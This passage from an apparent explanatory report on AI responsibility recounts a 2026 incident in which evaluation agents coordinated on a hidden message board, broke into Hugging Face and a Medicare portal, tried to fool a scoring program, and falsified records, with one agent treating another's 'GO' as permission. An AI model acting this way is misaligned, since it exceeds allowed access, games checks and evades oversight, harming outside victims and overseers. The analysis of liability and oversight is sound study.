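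Another objection, from a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that the people who worked on a system cannot be responsible as a group, because only the machine connects them and they join, leave and change jobs. Noh can avoid most of this objection by giving each person separate duties, but a company would still need to make sure somebody takes over the duties of an engineer who leaves.

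Noh's argument also draws on experiments in which ordinary people hold AI systems responsible, and there is good evidence that many do. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), participants in the United States, Japan and Germany judged a military case. On average, they rated the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale and held a human-robot team about as responsible as a team of two humans.

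These participants thought that someone or something was responsible. But Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons concerned whether anyone deserves blame, and people can want to blame someone who doesn't deserve it. They also may not mean "blame" literally. A participant who gives an AI five out of seven for blame may mean only that it caused the harm. Noh's *Interpreting ordinary uses of psychological and moral terms in the AI domain* (2023) examines whether people speak literally when they describe robots in such terms.

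How much ratings of blame count as evidence of who is responsible depends partly on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon (2024) regard a question of "metaphysical priority" as one of the key open issues in the debate about responsibility gaps. On one view, people are responsible or not regardless of whether others hold them responsible, so a survey of blame can be as mistaken as a survey about the causes of a disease. On another view, being responsible depends on people's practices of holding one another responsible. What people do is then closer to being evidence, though a quick reaction to a brief scenario is still a poor guide to a practice that includes excuses, trials and appeals.

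On either view, ratings are better evidence if people stand by them after learning the facts and seeing how they judged similar cases. Researchers could show participants that they had blamed the same machine more when its backup was another machine, and ask whether they thought the type of backup mattered. If most then changed their ratings, the original ratings would only weakly support treating the two cases differently. The ratings would merit philosophers' serious attention if participants kept them and gave a good reason.

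The ratings are useful for prediction even if they are unjustified. A manufacturer that wants to know what a jury will do, or a regulator deciding whether lawsuits will keep cars safe, needs to know how people actually assign blame.

### Why is it wrong to rob someone?

People can also treat a machine as a moral agent by trusting its moral judgment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's explanations of why ten actions were or were not wrong with those of university students. The actions ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers selected the best student answers from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first answer each time. They then showed the ten pairs of answers to 286 American adults without saying that a computer had written any of the answers.

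Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy than students' explanations, and their author as more virtuous and a better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion. The effect size for overall quality was large (*r* = −0.64; negative values favour GPT-4), but this mainly reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4. Scores for each quality could run from −10 (GPT-4 preferred in all ten pairs) to +10 (the student preferred in all ten). The median was −3 for intelligence and −1 for virtue, so the typical participant preferred GPT-4 in only a few more pairs than the student.

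Then the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but 80.1 per cent of participants were right more than half the time. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length as clues, and GPT-4's answers were longer on average, at 405 characters against 324 for the others. Participants may also have recognised GPT-4's answers by their quality. When the researchers had asked who wrote the passages, before revealing that a computer was involved, only seven people suggested a machine.

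GPT-4 therefore failed to pass for human, although it did better than the students on quality. As with Volokh's test for machine judges, a panel can prefer a piece of writing without learning much about what its author would do. Being a moral agent involves acting on moral reasons, including when that requires sacrifice, and being morally responsible for what one does. An explanation of why robbery is wrong is very little evidence of either. Aharoni and colleagues point out that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

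The die-roll experiments provide a rough version of the missing comparison. Most participants thought GPT-4 explained wrongdoing better than a class's best students, but it also obeyed nearly every instruction to lie as much as possible about the rolls. About half the people who received such instructions refused. A reminder about fairness usually made GPT-4 report honestly, so moral language did affect its behaviour. But someone else had to supply the reminder, and a person looking for moral advice could not have told from GPT-4's explanations that it would need one.

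## The Hugging Face break-in: who answers for AI agents

In the die-roll experiments, programs lied because people had told them to or had hinted that they wanted more money. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its own AI agents when hundreds of them cheated, apparently without anyone asking them to, and in the process broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing for itself when to run code, search the web or use other tools.

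### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI models can hack. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

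METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

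Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. They expected the scoring program to check how they had got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. On either account the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they had got the flag.

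The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also got into OpenAI's own systems. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and one called the group's actions "clearly unethical".

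### What OpenAI's staff knew

The technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
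| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed. |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents and then to the connection with Hugging Face. They stopped the ExploitGym runs. |
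| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved. |

The leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board, although other staff had come across it twice. OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around tools that didn't work.

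OpenAI's announcement says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says "could have". Only the announcement's wording comes close to admitting carelessness.

OpenAI shut down the model that had done most of the hacking. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates them with tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task, or to stop, instead of looking for a way around it.

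Almost everything the public knows about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in their analysis. Their investigation covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. The agents disobeyed the prompt if it told them to stay inside the test environment, but whoever wrote it bears more responsibility if it told them to succeed by any means, as with the vague profit goals in the die-roll experiments.

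### The Medicare portal

While reviewing its older records, OpenAI found that on 18 June another internal agent had broken into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of the portal and opened internal files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

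This agent did less damage, but its behaviour is more surprising. Evaluators who tell agents to hack one program should expect that some may try to hack another. Someone who asks for spending figures has much less reason to expect a break-in.

OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian authorities until 10 September, when it emailed an address for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

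Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company's response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff had also thought of the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical people. OpenAI now notifies those affected even if it has only partial information, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

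Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is a serious problem for accountability, because Services Australia could not demand an explanation for a breach it had not noticed. A legal duty to report breaches, which OpenAI said it would welcome, would help only if companies look for them.

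### Moral agents without minds

Suppose Dana Lind, a health economist, buys an AI agent and gives it the same task about skin medicines, and it breaks into the same portal. She could blame the company that developed the agent, the people who evaluated it before it went on sale, or herself for using it. OpenAI was the developer, evaluator and user in both real cases, although other people had designed ExploitGym.

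Lind might also want to blame the agent. In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. To count as an agent, it has to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an outside trigger, and adapt the rules by which it does so. Whether it meets these conditions depends on what an observer takes into account, which they call the level of abstraction. They consider an agent moral if it can do good or harm. Their example is a search-and-rescue dog, which does good when it finds a missing person.

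Floridi and Sanders call such agents accountable but not responsible. By "accountable" they mean that the agent is the source of a wrong and that others may correct the agent, not that it has a duty to explain itself. They suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting a harmful program. OpenAI did something similar when it shut down its model and locked away the files needed to run it.

On this view, people can say that the break-ins were wrong without first finding someone to blame. But it is hard to say which agent committed the wrong in July, because the 700 attackers were separate runs, most of them of the same model. If the shutdown was a punishment, and some of the agents that refused were also runs of that model, then OpenAI punished them along with the attackers. It makes more sense to see the shutdown as a safety measure, which doesn't require deciding whether the model is a moral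 agent.

The agents would also be poor at explaining their actions. They researched how to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators can learn a lot from those records, but someone other than the agents has to confirm that they are accurate.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers are not moral agents, because they have no mental states and so cannot intend to do anything. But she didn't regard them as morally neutral. People design a system to behave in certain ways and other people set it to work, so its behaviour reflects the intentions of both. On Johnson's view, both Lind and the developer that sold Lind the agent remain answerable for what the agent does.

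Nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face, so it fits Johnson's account less neatly than a program that does what its designers planned. But the designers did intend the agents to be persistent, and the evaluators intended them to hack. Both groups are responsible for combining persistence with hacking without adequate barriers, even though they did not want the result. Lind intended only to get some figures. Unless she had reason to think the agent might break in somewhere, most of the responsibility lies with the developer, and with the evaluators if they missed or ignored earlier signs of this behaviour.

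### Is an AI agent like a corporation?

People hold corporations responsible even though corporations don't have minds in the ordinary sense. The philosopher Christian List compared them with AI systems in 2021. In his view, any agent can be responsible for a choice if the choice is morally significant, the agent can understand and judge the options, and it controls which one it takes. List saw no reason in principle why an AI system could not one day meet these conditions.

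The July agents could have stopped, as some of them did, and several wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. But writing that an action is unauthorised is weak evidence that an agent understands why authorisation matters. The agent that took another agent's "GO" as permission seems to have had a poor grasp of who can give permission.

Even if an agent met List's conditions, holding it responsible would be of little use to a victim unless it owned property that a court could take, as a corporation does. To solve this, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, so that a society can give an AI system only the useful ones without deciding what AI really is. In maritime law, a court can "arrest" a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has caused, which helps when the owner is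 abroad or hard to identify. An AI agent that earns enough to pay for its servers might keep running after its owner dies, and courts could treat it the same way.

That is a good argument when an agent has no owner, but OpenAI's agents had a rich one. Giving such agents legal personality could make victims worse off. Suppose Lind's developer sets up each agent as a separate legal person with $10,000 in its account. If one does $3 million of damage and the developer is not liable for the rest, the victims lose $2,990,000. A law that made agents legal persons would at least need to require enough insurance to cover such losses.

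List's comparison may fit OpenAI better than it fits the agents. Different employees knew about the message board, the unauthorised internet access and the compromised service, but the leaders who responded on 5 July lacked some of this information. The company had enough warning to act, even if no one person did. This supports holding the corporation responsible for failing to combine the information, in addition to anything its employees did wrong.

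### Many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson examined how the problem of many hands, familiar from the Therac-25 accidents, affects governments. He preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, knew and could have done. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or blaming everybody, lets too many people off. The person at the top may have known nothing, and if everybody is to blame, nobody has to explain their own actions.

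At OpenAI, the contributors include:

- the engineers whose training rewarded agents for getting around obstacles,
- the people who left the monitoring system off for these evaluations,
- the team that saw the unauthorised activity in May,
- the on-call staff who let the run continue in June,
- whoever allowed evaluations to resume on 7 July.

The on-call staff are the easiest to criticise, because they had the chance to stop a run whose agents were already misbehaving. That run was not the one that attacked Hugging Face, but stopping it might have led to a closer look. The staff could easily become a moral crumple zone, like the operator of Uber's test car. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules gave them too little guidance. If so, the managers in charge of those rules are at least as responsible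 as the staff.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996 and added three barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them. She recommended strict liability for defective software sold to consumers, which would make the producer pay even without proof of carelessness. If that applied to Lind's agent, the developer would have to compensate the people the agent harmed, and could argue with its evaluators and suppliers afterwards. Lind would still have to answer for her own part, such as ignoring a warning that the agent was trying to log in somewhere.

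### What AB 316 rules out

A California law, AB 316, addresses Nissenbaum's complaint about blaming the computer. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to Lind as well as to her developer, and arguably also to an evaluator who uses a model only to test it.

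The act does not make any of them liable. They may still raise other defences and offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was at fault.

Suppose Hugging Face spent $2 million repairing its systems and sued OpenAI for negligence. As in a malpractice claim, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to meet that duty and caused a loss as a result. OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents had acted on their own. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that flaws in Hugging Face's own security contributed. It might also deny owing any duty, because California's courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

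The warnings in May and June would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen something like this. The legal test is usually whether a person could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Agents had already reached the internet without permission, so an attack on an outside company was not a remote possibility.

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards. It wants a court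 order forbidding OpenAI to let its technology enter other people's computers without authorisation. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

The non-profit was not a victim of the attack, and private claimants under California's unfair competition law normally have to show that they lost money or property. AB 316 does little to help with this, and it may not apply to the case at all because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff".

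The other difficulty is that the computer crime law the non-profit relies on forbids knowing access without permission, and barring a defence does not prove that OpenAI knew. An employee's knowledge can count as the company's, but it is not settled whether an AI agent's written reasoning can. If it can, the agents' remarks about being unauthorised would be very damaging to OpenAI. Otherwise, companies may escape this law by leaving their agents unwatched, and negligence claims become more important.

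California's attorney general can sue without showing a personal loss. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly tested a dangerous product without adequate safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

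*Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had made 27 public. The court can infer little from this total about what OpenAI could foresee in July unless it also knows how many of the incidents OpenAI had discovered by then. For example, the Medicare breach had already happened, but OpenAI did not yet know about it.

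### Oversight before the agent acts

Lawsuits address harm only after it happens. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, ask how people can oversee an agent that acts too often for anyone to check each step. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a woman who leads a research group. If it handled 30 an hour and she spent two minutes checking each, she would have no time for research. Reviewing a monthly summary would be quicker, but by then the agent might already have sent a confidential draft to a journalist.

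Baum and colleagues propose that the researcher write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, with rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. The agent works within the agenda, and afterwards she inspects what it did and improves the agenda. A human secretary would learn much of the agenda's content from training and conversation, but the researcher has to spell it out for the agent.

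The proposal builds on the tracking condition for meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons close to an action from more distant ones. An agent could satisfy the close reasons by sending every reply promptly and politely, and still damage the group's reputation by declining the wrong invitations. The agenda is meant to make the distant reasons explicit.

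They hold that whoever sets the agenda is strictly answerable in Kiener's sense, even without fault, because she could have taken precautions. This seems reasonable for the researcher, who chose the agent and knows her correspondents. It is harsher on Lind. If she had written "use only public pages, and stop if the figures are not there", and the agent had broken in anyway, she could explain her instructions, but only the developer could explain why the agent ignored them.

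Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. The agenda may leave something out (specification), reach the agent in a distorted form (translation), or fail to constrain what the agent does (compliance), and people may not learn from what happened (inspection). In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation, and some recognised that they were outside their task, so compliance clearly failed. Without the prompt, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far specification also failed. Inspection had failed weeks earlier, when different teams noticed the misbehaviour but the company did not draw the right conclusions.

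The July case therefore shows the risk of relying on an agenda alone. Technical barriers have to back it up, and somebody has to watch for signs that the agent is ignoring it. Baum and colleagues accept this, since they regard advance oversight as a complement to intervention while the agent is running. Their most useful idea for ExploitGym may be the conditions for stopping. An agent that could get credit for reporting "this task appears to be impossible" would have had less reason to look for another way to pass.

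### Is accountability mathematically impossible?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim that better oversight cannot solve the problem once agents become autonomous enough. They offer a proof that no system for assigning responsibility to individual people and agents can then meet four conditions:

- **Attributability**: only those who contributed causally to an outcome are responsible for it.
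- **Foreseeability**: nobody's share of responsibility is greater than their ability to predict the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity**: for every type of outcome, at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness**: the shares add up to the whole.

The proof applies to groups in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. It models an agent's behaviour as a mixture, part of which comes from the agent's own policy. It also requires every agent's "compound autonomy" to be above a threshold. Compound autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how often the agent does things its supervisor would not approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.8 and 0.75 has a compound autonomy of 0.6.

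The threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of a minimal group in the model. A simplified calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a person and an agent jointly cause an outcome, and each can predict only 40 per cent of it. Under the foreseeability condition, they can together bear at most 80 per cent of the responsibility. Nobody bears the remaining 20 per cent, which violates completeness. If each of *n* participants can predict at most 1 − *a* of the outcome, their shares total at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For two participants, this means *a* is greater than 0.5.

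The most doubtful assumption is completeness, which treats responsibility as a fixed amount to divide up. If two people each deliberately poison the same man's drink, neither is only half to blame, and the law often makes each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga regard this practice as a model for the shared accountability that would be needed above the threshold. But the practice long predates AI agents, so courts already had a way around the theorem.

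The foreseeability condition is also stricter than ordinary practice. Strict liability doesn't require it, and neither does Kiener's answerability. Even where foreseeability matters, whether an outcome is foreseeable depends on how precisely it is described. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July to learn about a scoring program, but after the events of May and June it could have predicted that agents might get onto the internet and attack someone.

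According to the theorem, more oversight cannot help "at a fixed autonomy level". But the level was not fixed in July, because staff could have stopped the run, given the agents less time or kept the safeguards on. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Much of the responsibility people want to assign is for choosing the level of autonomy, which the theorem takes as given.

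The theorem may not even apply to the July agents. People restarted the evaluation after repairing the system, and the agents found new ways around the repairs, which could count as a loop. But during the attack, the agents mostly responded to one another. Such communication raises what Tibebu and Shemtaga call social autonomy. An agent that sent 58 messages or files on its own initiative, about the average on the message board, and none at a person's direction would score 58/59, or 0.98. Social autonomy is not part of the threshold, though, so this unsupervised coordination does not directly affect whether the theorem applies.

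All of Tibebu and Shemtaga's predictions held when they tested them on 3,000 computer-generated groups. This is a useful check on the mathematics, but the groups were built to fit the model, so the test can't show that real organisations fit it. That would require measuring how far an agent's beliefs and actions depend on its supervisors in a real company. The theorem does establish that the four conditions can conflict, so one has to be given up. Completeness is the easiest to give up, since Hugging Face could hold OpenAI fully liable for its loss without anyone working out what percentage of the blame belongs to each engineer.
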